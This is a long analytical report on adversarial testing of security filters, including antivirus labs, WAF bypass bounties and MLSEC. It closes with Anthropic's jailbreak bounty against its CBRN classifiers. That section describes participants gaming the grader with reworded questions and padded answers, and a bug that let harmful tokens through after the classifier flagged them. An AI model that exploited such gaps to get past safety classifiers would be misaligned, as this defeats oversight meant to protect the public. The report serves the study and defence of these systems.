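| Avast | 75 | 23 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 75 | 22 | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Panda | 74 | 22 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Scanguard | 71 | 23 | 86% | 100% | 95% |
| Malwarebytes | 74 | 25 | 98% | 92% | 94% |
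| TotalAV | 70 | 24 | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Webroot | 75 | 15 | 81% | 97% | 91% |

Overall, the products stopped 98.7% of the public attacks but 90.5% of the targeted ones. Webroot stopped every public attack but let through ten of the 25 targeted ones, even though the testers used well-known tools.

The total rating hides much of this. SE Labs gives a product one point for detecting an attack and two more for blocking it, and takes away five if the attack compromises the computer. This is why Webroot's protection rating is 81% although it stopped 90 of the 100 attacks. But a product can earn up to 400 points for protection and up to 680 for leaving harmless software and websites alone, so Webroot's total rating was 91%, which earned it an AA award, the second-highest grade. Malwarebytes, which stopped every targeted attack, received the same grade because it blocked or restricted some harmless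 items.

The laboratories also disagree about which products are slightly worse. TotalAV detected everything at AV-TEST and won the top award in AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), but it missed five of SE Labs' 75 public attacks. Malwarebytes lost points for protection at AV-TEST but missed only one of SE Labs' 100 attacks.

### Why samples age

When an antivirus vendor receives a copy of a new malicious file, it can write a signature (a pattern that identifies the file) and send it to all its customers. Vendors get copies from customers, from one another and from services such as VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus engines. Most products may detect a file within days, even if hardly any did at first. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that engines on VirusTotal detected a month's worth of emailed malware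 only about 22% of the time on the first day.

A test on last month's malware therefore largely measures how well vendors have caught up with known malware. This is useful because much of the malware that reaches ordinary users has already reached other people. A test on files made for the test measures whether a product can recognize something no vendor has seen. AV-TEST's live test falls between the two, because its 24-hour limit starts when the lab discovers the malware, and some vendors may already have a copy by then.

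Attackers can keep their files new by altering them. In a 2008 talk, *Race to zero with online scanners*, Lau, a researcher at the antivirus company Sophos, said that malware authors were already using online scanners to work out how to avoid detection. A file that criminals have checked this way will get past those scanners on the day it is released, however well the scanners scored on older files.

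### Consumer Reports and its 5,500 variants

In 2006 the US magazine Consumer Reports tested 12 antivirus products on 5,500 new variants of known viruses. It hired a consultancy, Independent Security Evaluators, to help make the variants (Seltzer, 2006, *Ethics and Virus Testing*). The magazine wanted to see how the products would handle threats that were not yet on any signature list. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, defended the idea in Datamation's *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's Dummy Viruses*. He said people need products that predict new threats because vendors can't always update signatures instantly.

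The antivirus industry almost unanimously opposed the test. John Hawes, a consultant at Virus Bulletin, said in its *Test company creates malware* (2006) that there was no need to create malware when criminals were writing plenty. Igor Muttik of McAfee warned that viruses made for testing can leak. According to Sunbelt Blog's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review*, Muttik also attacked the magazine's claim that its variants were the kind people would most likely encounter in real life, which the testers had no way of knowing.

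Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* raised the more technical problem that nobody outside the test knew whether the altered viruses still worked, and suggested having another testing body check them. The director of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, called the test's method fair and rigorous. Harley (2006) responded with a sarcastic open letter in *AV Testing SANS virus creation*.

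The objection that the variants may not have worked seems the most serious, because broken samples distort a block rate. The danger of a leak was real but probably small, because criminals were already releasing new malware every day. Muttik's point about real life is correct, but it applies to some extent to any test of how products will handle future threats.

Muttik said there was a more scientific way to measure protection against new malware. The usual alternative is a retrospective test, in which the tester stops updating a product, then tests it on malware that appears later. The samples are new to the product, and nobody has to create them. But the tester has to cut the product off from its vendor's online services, which now do much of the detecting. The test also doesn't involve an adaptive attacker, because the malware's writers weren't trying to beat that particular product.

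### Race to Zero

The Race to Zero contest did involve adaptive attackers. It took place in August 2008 during DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, though DEF CON didn't organize it. Under the rules in the contest's announcement, *The Race to Zero* (2008), contestants received known malicious files, altered them and uploaded them to a website that ran them through several antivirus engines. The first person or team to get a file past every engine won the round, and each round was harder than the last.

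BetaNews' *Commercial antivirus software rendered useless in hours* (2008) reported that contestants got seven viruses and three exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) past five engines. According to bogan, who posted the results on DEF CON's forum, one team finished in 2 hours and 20 minutes, an average of 14 minutes per file. The files were old and famous, and one of the viruses was 20 years old.

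Before the contest, Roger Thompson of the antivirus company AVG called it "a dumb idea" in ABC News' *Security Vendors Slam Defcon Virus Contest*, saying that vendors were already processing about 30,000 samples a day. In a message that FitzGerald (2008) quoted on a security mailing list, Toralv Dirro of McAfee argued that the contest could teach nothing that people hadn't already shown in the early 1990s.

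The organizers said they wanted to show users that antivirus software isn't a complete defense, and how much effort it takes to get past it. They also expected some products to be much easier to beat than others. A researcher at Secureworks, a security company now owned by Sophos, predicted that vendors would do badly, dismiss the results in their marketing, and then improve their products.

Dirro's argument partly supports the organizers. If experts had known since the early 1990s that altered viruses could get past scanners, they also knew that a high score on unaltered ones was a poor measure of this risk. Most buyers probably didn't know. The contest also measured how long the alterations took, but only for one team. It tested only file scanning, while a complete product can also watch what a program does after it starts.

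### Imperva's VirusTotal study

The next dispute centered on the same limitation. In 2012 Imperva, the WAF vendor, and students at the Technion, an Israeli university, used VirusTotal to test about 40 antivirus products on 82 malware samples. Imperva's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Antivirus Solutions* (2012) reported that the initial detection rate of a new virus was below 5%. Some vendors took up to four weeks to detect a sample.

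Imperva's press release, *Antivirus solutions in study unable to detect newly created viruses* (2012), called spending on security "misaligned". The Register's *Anti-virus products are rubbish, says Imperva* (2013) repeated the study's conclusion that spending on antivirus was out of proportion to its effectiveness. Imperva sells other kinds of security product, so it stood to gain if companies moved money away from antivirus.

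In IT Pro's *Imperva anti-virus study "flawed", claims IT security expert*, Rik Ferguson of the antivirus company Trend Micro called Imperva's method flawed and unrealistic. Imperva defended its findings. A paper quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AV ‘provides insufficient protection’ claims new report* explains the main problem, which is that VirusTotal doesn't use all the layers of a modern security product. On a real computer, the product might block the website the file comes from or stop the program once it starts behaving suspiciously.

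The critics were right that 5% is not the block rate of a complete antivirus product. The choice of samples also lowered the figure. Imperva described its files as "previously non-cataloged", and antivirus scanners will miss most files that nobody has cataloged. Krebs on Security's figure of 22% came from the same website in the same year, but was based on malware that criminals had sent in bulk emails.

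Even so, both figures suggest that scanning alone missed most malware on its first day. They don't show how often the other layers would have protected the user. Measuring that would have required running complete products against the same new files on the same day.

AV-TEST's and AV-Comparatives' live tests now come fairly close to this, and both labs have added harder tests of targeted attacks. In September 2026, 11 of 14 products passed AV-Comparatives' EPR test for business products, according to PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). But results from such tests can be incomplete. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026), which covers one specialized type of attack, explains that the lab publishes reports only for vendors that pass, so readers can't tell how many failed.

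### The AMTSO Standard and the NSS Labs lawsuits

Antivirus vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, amid these disputes. Under its Standard, now at version 1.3, the tester notifies vendors and publishes a test plan. Vendors that register as participants, as Imperva did for SecureIQLab's tests, receive rights in return for formal assurances. Vendors can comment in two phases, and AMTSO reports on whether the tester complied with the Standard.

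Testers give different amounts of notice. AMTSO records that SecureIQLab gave notice of its 2026 firewall test on November 11, 2025, 39 days before the test began. The test's second comment phase opened in September 2026, about a month after the results came out. AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Business Test Series 2026* (2026) lists February 4 as the date of both the notice and the start of AV-TEST's business tests. Only two of the 14 vendors in that series became participants.

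Notice and comments help vendors catch mistakes, but they don't make the attacks harder. A test can comply with the Standard and still use attacks that nearly every product stops.

In February 2017 the security company CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs, the US laboratory that Imperva had also criticized, from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon product. CrowdStrike disputed how NSS had set up the product, and argued that NSS had obtained the software improperly and that the test was incomplete. The judge refused to block publication, and NSS released the results.

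In September 2018 NSS filed an antitrust suit in California against AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. NSS accused the vendors of using the AMTSO Standard to organize a boycott of laboratories that didn't follow it. AMTSO denied the accusation.

Neither case went to trial. NSS and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019, and NSS withdrew its results for Falcon, saying that the product's prevention features hadn't been properly switched on during the test. Because this statement came with a settlement, it is weaker evidence than an independent finding. NSS dropped its case against the remaining defendants in December 2019 and went out of business the following year. No court decided whether vendors may jointly refuse to work with testers that reject their standard.

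### MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, avoids arguments about scores by not giving products an overall score. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of the methods attackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group step by step on a network that the product monitors. At each step they record whether the product showed nothing, a general alert, or an explanation of what the attacker was doing. The evaluations therefore mainly measure visibility, or how much a security team could have seen, although later rounds also test blocking.

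MITRE publishes these records without ranking the products. Vendors then calculate their own scores, and several usually advertise 100% from the same round. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on their products and customers. Buyers therefore can't use the 2025 results to compare some of the best-known products. The absence isn't evidence that the three companies expected to do badly, since all of them had taken part before and advertised their results.

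### The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) tested a newer kind of antivirus filter, a model that learns from examples to tell malware from harmless files. In 2019, Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* announced the first contest and argued that such models are much less brittle than signatures because they can recognize new and altered malware. Contestants had to alter malicious files so that they still worked but the models missed them.

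In 2020 the organizers added a track for defenders, who could submit their own models for others to attack. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* called this an essential improvement. According to *Against All Odds* (2020), a paper by the winning defenders, a model had to detect at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless files, and answer within five seconds to qualify. The paper attributes the winning system's resistance to a combination of different defenses, including one that took earlier queries into account.

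The attackers could see only each model's final verdict on a file. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) says that the organizers would run the final files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they still worked. This check addressed the main technical objection to the Consumer Reports test. The ranking also rewarded contestants for using fewer queries.

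The 2021 contest ran from August 6 to September 17 and added a track on phishing, according to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). Six malware detection models met the limit of 1% false positives. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) says the models "performed admirably" against almost 90,000 submissions, but the top contestants each got 25 to 32 malicious files past all six.

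The winner achieved 196 evasions with only 600 queries, equivalent to trying 100 files on all six models, with each file evading about two on average. Results across all submissions therefore understate how easily a skilled attacker could evade the models. CUJO AI notes that the top attackers had also done best as defenders and that knowing their own models gave them a slight advantage, so an outsider might have needed more queries.

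These models judged files without running them, so attackers didn't have to evade a later layer that monitors the program's behavior, as they would with a complete antivirus product. But the limit of 1% false positives was generous. At that rate, a product would have raised about 15,000 false alarms on the 1.5 million harmless files in AV-TEST's 2026 test, where most products raised only one or two. A commercial product has to be much more cautious about blocking files, which makes it harder to catch altered malware by scanning alone.

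The 2022 contest replaced the malware track with face recognition, kept the phishing track and stopped counting queries in the ranking. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 891,640 requests for face recognition and 78,214 for phishing, and the phishing winner wasn't the contestant who sent the most.

That seems to have been the last MLSEC. Researchers continued the work in 2025 with a contest on Android malware detection at SaTML, an academic conference on machine learning security. AI Village, the DEF CON group where MLSEC began, turned to language models and held a large public red-teaming event for them in 2023.

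## What happened when firewall and antivirus bypasses were rewarded?

Three well-documented programs rewarded outsiders for getting past a WAF. The ModSecurity team offered a T-shirt in 2011, Yahoo paid bounties for bypasses of the Core Rule Set in 2022, and the web hosting company Vercel offered $50,000 per technique in 2025. All three produced working bypasses, although an earlier attempt at the Core Rule Set bounty had produced none. Antivirus vendors have been much less willing to pay for malware their products miss.

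### The ModSecurity challenge

In 2011 ModSecurity belonged to the security company Trustwave, which is now part of LevelBlue. LevelBlue's *Announcing the ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge* sets out the rules. The team placed ModSecurity, running the Core Rule Set, in front of four demonstration websites from companies that sell vulnerability scanners. Contestants had to inject commands into a site's database and then extract the names of its users, tables and columns.

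The first person to do this on each site won the speed level. On the harder level, contestants had to extract the same information without triggering any of ModSecurity's alerts for incoming attacks, and everyone who succeeded got a T-shirt.

The setup helped contestants by showing a warning at the top of the page whenever ModSecurity detected an attack. They knew at once whether an attempt had failed, which real attackers often have to guess. The rules were also public, so contestants could study them or test attacks on a private copy.

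LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge* reports more than 650 participants, counting each internet address as one participant. The count is rough because one person can use several addresses and an office can share one.

At least six people or teams completed the harder level. Two succeeded because of gaps in the organizers' configuration: one set of rules was switched off, and the rules didn't inspect one part of the request where an attack could hide. Two others exploited the same weakness in how ModSecurity cleaned up a request before checking it, and the same changes dealt with both bypasses, so there were fewer separate flaws than winners.

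The team rewrote many of the SQL injection rules and released them as version 2.2.1. Some of the new rules detect general signs of an attack instead of particular commands, which may have raised the false positive rate.

### Time-to-hack

Ryan Barnett of the ModSecurity team used the logs to work out how long the winners of the harder level took. Richard Bejtlich's TaoSecurity blog post *SQL Injection Challenge and Time-Based Security* reproduces the figures.

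| | Requests sent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Average winner | 433 | 72 hours |
| Lowest figure for any winner | 118 | 10 hours |

To measure what he called "time-to-hack", Barnett traced earlier requests from the address behind each winning attack, including tests on a public demonstration page for the rules. He thought a WAF should make an attack take much longer, so that the site's staff have time to notice and respond, even though it can't make the site hack-proof.

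This is the idea behind time-based security, which the security writer Winn Schwartau popularized in the 1990s. A defense is good enough if

P > D + R

where P is how long the protection holds, D is how long the staff take to detect the attack, and R is how long they take to respond. Bejtlich took the shortest time, ten hours, as the value of P. A team that needs four hours to notice an attack and three to stop it would be in time. One that checks its alerts every morning could easily be too late.

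The attacker may be hard to spot even if the staff have days to do it. The average winner sent about six requests an hour. The example website from the first section gets a million requests a day, so 433 requests over three days would be about one in 7,000. Many of those 433 would trigger alerts, but the site's filter would block about 33,000 requests over the same period, more than 90% of them harmless. The staff would have to notice that one address kept coming back.

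A reader of Bejtlich's post pointed out that attackers would probably use most of these evasions only if a firewall was obviously blocking their attacks. If a monitor doesn't block traffic, attackers have no reason to disguise their attacks, so the attacks are easier to detect, but they also get through.

The average leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Suppose 100 people attack a filter. Five succeed after an average of 72 hours, and the other 95 give up after 20 hours each. The average time-to-hack is 72 hours, but the total effort per success is much higher:

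(5 × 72 + 95 × 20) ÷ 5 = 452 hours

The average therefore makes the filter look easier to beat than it is for a typical attacker. But it overstates how well the filter protects a popular website, because many people may attack the site at once and the first success is the one that matters. In 2011 the first success took at most ten hours of trying, and a larger crowd might have included someone faster.

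The ten-hour figure is more useful than the average because the failures don't affect it. At least one person got past those rules in that time. The figure is still inexact, because the logged times include hours when contestants slept or went to work, which makes them too long, and leave out any work on private copies of the rules, which makes them too short. Barnett accepted that the attackers' skill and the choice of defenses could raise or lower the numbers. Bejtlich considered them sound enough to use as benchmarks for some attackers and some defenses.

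### The Core Rule Set bounty

By 2022 the Core Rule Set protected many servers and was part of several commercial WAFs, but volunteers still did much of the work on it and couldn't afford a bounty. Yahoo's security team offered to pay for one, and Intigriti, a company that runs bounty programs, checked the incoming reports. Christian Folini, the project's co-lead, describes this in OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program*.

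The first attempt, open to the bounty hunters who usually worked on Yahoo's programs, drew no reports. The Core Rule Set consists mostly of long search patterns, many of them generated by a program, and none of the regular hunters wanted to learn how the patterns worked just to take part in one event. When one hunter asked why he would share a WAF bypass, Folini asked in return why he himself would share a rule that detects cross-site scripting.

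The hunter had a point about money, because a secret bypass can help someone win bounties on many websites that use the filter. The bypass loses that value once the developers fix the rules, so a bounty for the bypass itself has to compete with those earnings.

For the second attempt, Intigriti invited people who had already published WAF bypasses. The program ran from April 29 to May 19, 2022, and drew 175 reports containing 511 payloads (individual attack requests). The rules had probably not become much worse since the first attempt. The main difference was who tested them, so the earlier result of zero was almost no evidence that the rules were strong.

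#### One missed attack or a disabled rule set

Most of the payloads were single bypasses, attacks that the rules should have caught but didn't. Folini describes these as routine. The project receives many and fixes them one by one. An attacker who has one still needs a flaw in the website behind the filter.

The developers were far more worried about what they call a rule set bypass, in which the attacker sends something that stops the rules from working and can then send an ordinary attack undetected. A partial rule set bypass does this for only part of the traffic, such as the body of a request. In the coverage table from the first section, a rule set bypass can change a whole block of cells from "caught" to "missed", rather than the one cell that a single bypass changes.

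The bounty turned up about a dozen partial rule set bypasses and no full ones. The partial bypasses were a small share of the findings but included the most serious, so treating all 511 payloads as equally severe would have hidden the most important result. Several looked harmless at first, and the developers realized only later that someone could use them to switch off part of the filter.

#### Counting reports or counting payloads

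The program numbered, checked and paid for each report as one unit, but hunters often put several payloads into one report or added more in the comments. Extra payloads could raise a report's severity, and the payment rose steeply with severity. Extra payloads also made Intigriti less likely to reject the report as a duplicate.

The average report contained about three payloads. Some payloads looked alike but needed fixes to different rules, and only someone who knew the Core Rule Set well could see this. Even duplicate reports needed checking, because the fix for the original report didn't always stop the payloads in the duplicate.

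So 175 is too low a count of separate weaknesses, and 511 is probably too high, because one rule change can stop several payloads. Counting separate repairs would be better. After the program, the project began giving every payload its own number, which at least keeps an unrepaired payload from being overlooked when its report is marked as repaired.

#### Nine months of repairs

Before the program, the developers estimated they could handle about two findings a week. At that rate, 175 reports would take about 20 months, and 511 separate payloads would take almost five years.

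The developers dealt with the partial rule set bypasses first, but some of these needed changes to ModSecurity itself. According to the OWASP CRS release notice, Trustwave received preliminary information on May 12 and full details only on June 15. It released a repaired ModSecurity on September 8, and the new rules followed on September 19, four months after the bounty ended, compared with the security industry's usual limit of 90 days. The developers blamed the delay on the difficulty of finding the critical reports among so many.

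Users weren't necessarily safe even then. Folini complained that many Linux distributions, which supply the software to a large share of users, hadn't adopted the new versions.

The single bypasses took longer. The project paid a developer to spend two weeks turning every payload into a command that resent the attack, so that anyone could check whether a repair worked. When the developers met for a week at the end of October, they started with 40 open payloads and soon had only a handful left. Then they replayed the whole collection and found that the rules still missed about 50. They had been closing reports after repairing one payload, assuming the repair would stop the others in the same report.

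The team also replaced the program that generated their search patterns, which had reached its limits, and converted dozens of existing patterns to a new format. About a dozen of the remaining attacks still required them to redesign some of the rules. In February 2023 the developers replayed the collection again and found no remaining bypasses, not counting five payloads they had decided not to fix because they considered them too exotic, harmless or outside the project's scope, and two findings that needed changes in software they didn't control.

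Yahoo paid hunters extra for including a fix with the bypass, which made about a third of the reports easier to close. Handling the reports still delayed version 4 of the Core Rule Set by a year, and OWASP CRS released it in February 2024.

The developers also wrote a script that adds the saved attacks to the project's permanent rule tests. This turns what adaptive attackers found into a fixed test, which the rules will naturally pass from then on.

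### Vercel's million-dollar bounty

On December 3, 2025, Meta disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in the widely used web software React. An attacker could take over a vulnerable server with a single request, without logging in. Updating the software removed the flaw, but some website owners feared the update would break their sites, and others didn't know they were using the affected part. WAF rules could protect their servers until they updated.

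Vercel was especially exposed because it maintains Next.js, a popular framework built on React, and hosts many sites that use it. Two days after the disclosure, it opened a bounty on the platform HackerOne, offering $50,000 for each new technique that got the React2Shell attack past its WAF.

To prove that a bypass worked, claimants had to read a secret value on a test site. A researcher who had helped Lachlan Davidson find the original flaw wrote on the blog sylvie.fyi that the two of them had a bypass ready when the program opened, but that Vercel had forgotten to put the secret value on the site.

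Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that the company worked with 116 researchers, paid out more than $1 million and updated the WAF 20 times in 48 hours. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* counts 20 techniques. Sylvie said the challenge lasted about a week, so the 48 hours probably cover only its busiest part.

The Core Rule Set has to stop many kinds of attack on almost any website. Vercel's bounty concerned only one known flaw, and Vercel controlled most of the software behind the filter, but researchers still found 20 ways to bypass it.

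Many of the bypasses worked because the filter and the website behind it interpreted the same request differently, so the filter let through a request that the website then processed as an attack. Such differences also led to winning entries in 2011 and some of the partial rule set bypasses in 2022.

The security company Hacktron found five bypasses and described the contest in *$170k in Bypasses* (2026). Its team found three, and half a day later saw that Vercel had changed the filter. The team then found two more. By the end, Vercel had largely stopped trying to interpret requests as a website would, and instead searched their raw text for signs of the attack. Hacktron believes this blocked all bypasses that relied on the filter and the website interpreting a request differently, but made the filter slower and possibly more prone to false positives.

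Two teams accounted for a large share of the results. Sylvie and Davidson were paid for five bypasses and Hacktron reported five, so without them the filter would have looked much stronger. Sylvie thought Vercel had underestimated how many capable people would devote themselves to the problem for $50,000.

Before the bounty opened, Sylvie and Davidson had been earning money by using bypasses to claim bounties from other companies. After more than ten hours of work, they got the React2Shell attack past Cloudflare's WAF and submitted several such reports that evening. They then sent their findings to Cloudflare. Once Vercel offered $50,000, they put almost all their effort into its challenge. The high reward seems to have made reporting a bypass more attractive than using it elsewhere, which the first Core Rule Set bounty had failed to do.

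After the contest, Hacktron tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could also find the bypasses. It did poorly when it couldn't see how the filter worked or test its ideas. With the filter's source code and a copy to attack, it found all the bypasses the team had found by hand, and a few more with the right prompts. Hacktron built this setup using what it learned from the contest, which helped the model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the times people took to find bypasses, such as the 72 hours from 2011, are now a poor guide to how long a filter will withstand attack.

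#### Were there 20 bypasses or 23?

Sylvie wrote that Vercel had paid for 23 unique bypasses, while Vercel and michielprins, the account of HackerOne's Michiel Prins, both counted 20 techniques.

Most likely, 23 is the number of paid reports, and some of them used the same technique. Two of the five bypasses on Sylvie's own list were versions of one idea. The payments also suggest that some reports earned less than the full amount. Hacktron received $170,000 for its five, less than the $250,000 that five full payments would have totaled. Twenty full payments come to exactly $1 million, and a few smaller ones would bring the total to Vercel's "over $1 million". Twenty-three full payments would have cost $1.15 million.

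No one can confirm this without the reports, which Vercel had not published when Sylvie wrote. But it is the same problem that the Core Rule Set developers had with reports and payloads, on a smaller scale.

### Measuring misses with a second defense

Attacks that get past a company's filter are harder to count than the ones it blocks, because the filter doesn't recognize them as attacks. Vercel could count them using another defense it had added to the servers that run its customers' websites. This defense stopped the React2Shell attack from running code even if the request had already passed the WAF.

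If the second defense stops an attack, the WAF must have missed it. Let W be the number of attacks that the WAF blocks, S the number that it misses but the second defense stops, and U the number that get past both. Vercel can count W and S, which gives

estimated block rate = W ÷ (W + S)

while the true figure is

true block rate = W ÷ (W + S + U)

Vercel reported that its WAF blocked more than 6 million attempts in the weeks after the disclosure. To use a made-up figure, if the second defense had stopped another 6,000, the WAF's estimated block rate would be 99.9%. Vercel concluded that the WAF had been "extraordinarily effective". In a post on X, Vercel's Malte Ubl (cramforce) described being able to measure the WAF's effectiveness as a side effect of having two layers.

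This is better evidence than most WAF vendors can offer, since it concerns real attacks on customers. But Vercel made the estimate itself, using data from its own systems, and has an obvious interest in the result.

The method also depends on U being small. If both defenses tend to miss the same attacks, those attacks won't appear in either count. That seems less likely here than with two similar filters, because the WAF examined incoming requests while the other defense acted on the running software. A summary of Ubl's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* says the other defense prevents code execution while React builds a page.

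A bigger problem is that the second defense may not have been in place everywhere from the start. On December 4, Sylvie tested a site hosted by Vercel and found that the attack worked once it was past the WAF, although Vercel's staff had said the platform had further protection. A Vercel engineer who posts as jrsyo later described moving a vast number of old websites to the new protected version, and said the WAF had never been the last line of defense. Both accounts can be true if the move was still under way on December 4. In that case, the estimate would be least reliable for the first days, when attackers could use bypasses that the bounty hadn't yet uncovered.

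Even a perfect estimate of the block rate would cover only the attacks that people happened to send. Many of the 6 million attempts probably came from automated tools that sent the same few attacks to site after site, and one good rule can stop them all. The WAF could therefore have blocked nearly everything sent to Vercel's customers in the month researchers found 20 ways past it.

Vercel's technology chief, Talha Tariq, told CyberScoop that the challenge was the "best million dollars spent". According to the summary of Ubl's post, Vercel also shared the techniques with other providers, so the fixes may have protected websites that it didn't host. In August 2026 Vercel announced another million-dollar challenge, this time for a sandbox that isolates code written by AI agents.

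### Which bypasses vendors pay for

Vercel's offer was unusual because it covered a single emergency and lasted only about a week. Vendors with permanent bounties must decide whether to pay for every missed attack, and most pay for only some.

Cloudflare accepts WAF bypasses only if they work on a test site it set up for researchers. Shah explained in *Announcing the public launch of Cloudflare's bug bounty program* (2022) that people had kept configuring their own servers in obviously insecure ways and then reporting that the WAF didn't block an attack. With a shared test site, everyone attacks the same configuration, and Cloudflare's staff can easily repeat the attack.

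Cloudflare's first program paid no money, and only 158 of the 1,197 reports it received were valid. Cloudflare gave T-shirts to the researchers who sent valid reports, as ModSecurity had, but customs and wrong sizes caused so much trouble that staff sometimes delivered the shirts by hand at conferences. Its later private program paid money and gave researchers more guidance, and 292 of 430 reports earned a reward.

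The test-site rule excludes some real risks. Two of the 2011 winners succeeded because of configuration gaps, and Cloudflare's customers presumably leave gaps too. Cloudflare would pay for a gap on its own test site but not for one that exists only on a customer's site. Its 2022 rewards ranged from $250 to $3,000, and even the highest was a small fraction of what Vercel later offered.

Antivirus vendors have a stronger reason to exclude ordinary misses from bounties, because people can produce them almost without limit. At Vercel's price, the winning team at Race to Zero would have earned $500,000 for ten files and less than two and a half hours' work, and even at Cloudflare's lowest rate, $2,500. The vendor could add signatures for all ten files the same day, but the team could then make more. Such a bounty would also pay people to create working malware, which antivirus testers have considered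 unethical since the dispute over Consumer Reports.

When Avast opened a bounty in 2013, it asked people not to report undetected malware. It offered to pay for certain scanner bypasses, but only those that a new virus definition couldn't fix. The Core Rule Set project similarly distinguishes between one missed attack and a disabled rule set. Both handle individual misses as routine maintenance and treat a weakness in the filter's design as a security flaw.

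Microsoft applies similar reasoning to Windows. In its criteria for security updates, it distinguishes security boundaries, which it promises to defend, from "defense-in-depth" features, which make attacks harder but aren't guaranteed to stop them. Bypassing one of these features doesn't normally qualify for a security update by itself, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a boundary. Folini made much the same point about WAFs. But Microsoft has made exceptions for discoveries that matter more widely. In 2013 it began offering up to $100,000 for new techniques that defeated the protections built into the latest version of Windows.

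These rules make sense for companies that have to pay for reports and fix the problems reported. But they also mean that a vendor's bounty record doesn't measure how often its filter fails. Avast asked people not to report malicious files that its scanner missed, so the scanner could have missed thousands in a year when Avast paid for no scanner bypasses.

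## How have jailbreak bounties for AI classifiers been run, and what did they find?

Companies that run jailbreak bounties for AI classifiers offer their top prizes for universal jailbreaks and pay less, or nothing, for a single prohibited answer. The Core Rule Set developers made a similar distinction when they treated a single missed attack as routine and a disabled rule set as an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI have each run several of these bounties, mostly using questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has published detailed results for some of its programs, while OpenAI's announcements give only the rules.

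Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. According to Sharma and colleagues, a language model uses this list to write many harmless and harmful requests and replies, and Anthropic then adds translations, rewordings and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks each request before the model answers. The other scores the reply while the model is writing it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. Users see the reply as it is written, so this classifier has to predict from the first part whether the whole reply will be harmful.

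### The prototype bounty

Anthropic announced its first bounty for such classifiers in the summer of 2024 and ran it through HackerOne. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Of these, 183 became active participants, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

Participants received ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had to find one strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the strategy worked on.

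To grade participants' answers, Anthropic put the same questions to a model without safety training and turned its replies into a list of key points for each question. A language model then scored the answers against these lists, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the model without safety training. For most of the program, participants could find out which of their answers had passed and resubmit once. A real attacker without expertise would not get this feedback and might not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

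None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Even with all of their reports combined, no participant passed on more than six under that standard. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the effort took 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. Anthropic's summary gives the low end of the estimate, "more than 3,000 hours."

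The partial successes are hard to interpret. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the scoring system. Some participants reworded a question until it seemed harmless, while others got the model to write very long answers that happened to cover many of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The questions also varied greatly in difficulty, with more than 30 reports passing the easiest but only four passing the hardest, so one or two hard questions could have prevented a universal jailbreak.

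One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged the harmful replies, but that a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) afterward. It didn't count this as a failure of the classifier. The exclusion makes sense in a test of classifiers, but the answers would have been just as useful to an attacker. Two winners of the 2011 ModSecurity challenge also benefited from mistakes in the setup around the filter. Cunningham and colleagues later listed reliable infrastructure as a separate security requirement.

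#### Why the prize was for a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need detailed help with many steps to make a weapon. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is

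0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The paper presents its full model, which also allows for partial answers, as an illustration. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. A real attacker might already know how to do some steps, or find the missing answers elsewhere, which would make a partial jailbreak more useful than the calculation implies.

#### The cost of the prototype

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, nearly all of it presumably harmless. Azure's firewall blocked a similar share of harmless requests, 54%, in Check Point's test. The prototype also needed a lot of computing power. The bounty showed that a very strict filter could withstand a few thousand hours of attack, but this one refused too many requests for Anthropic to have sold a product that used it.

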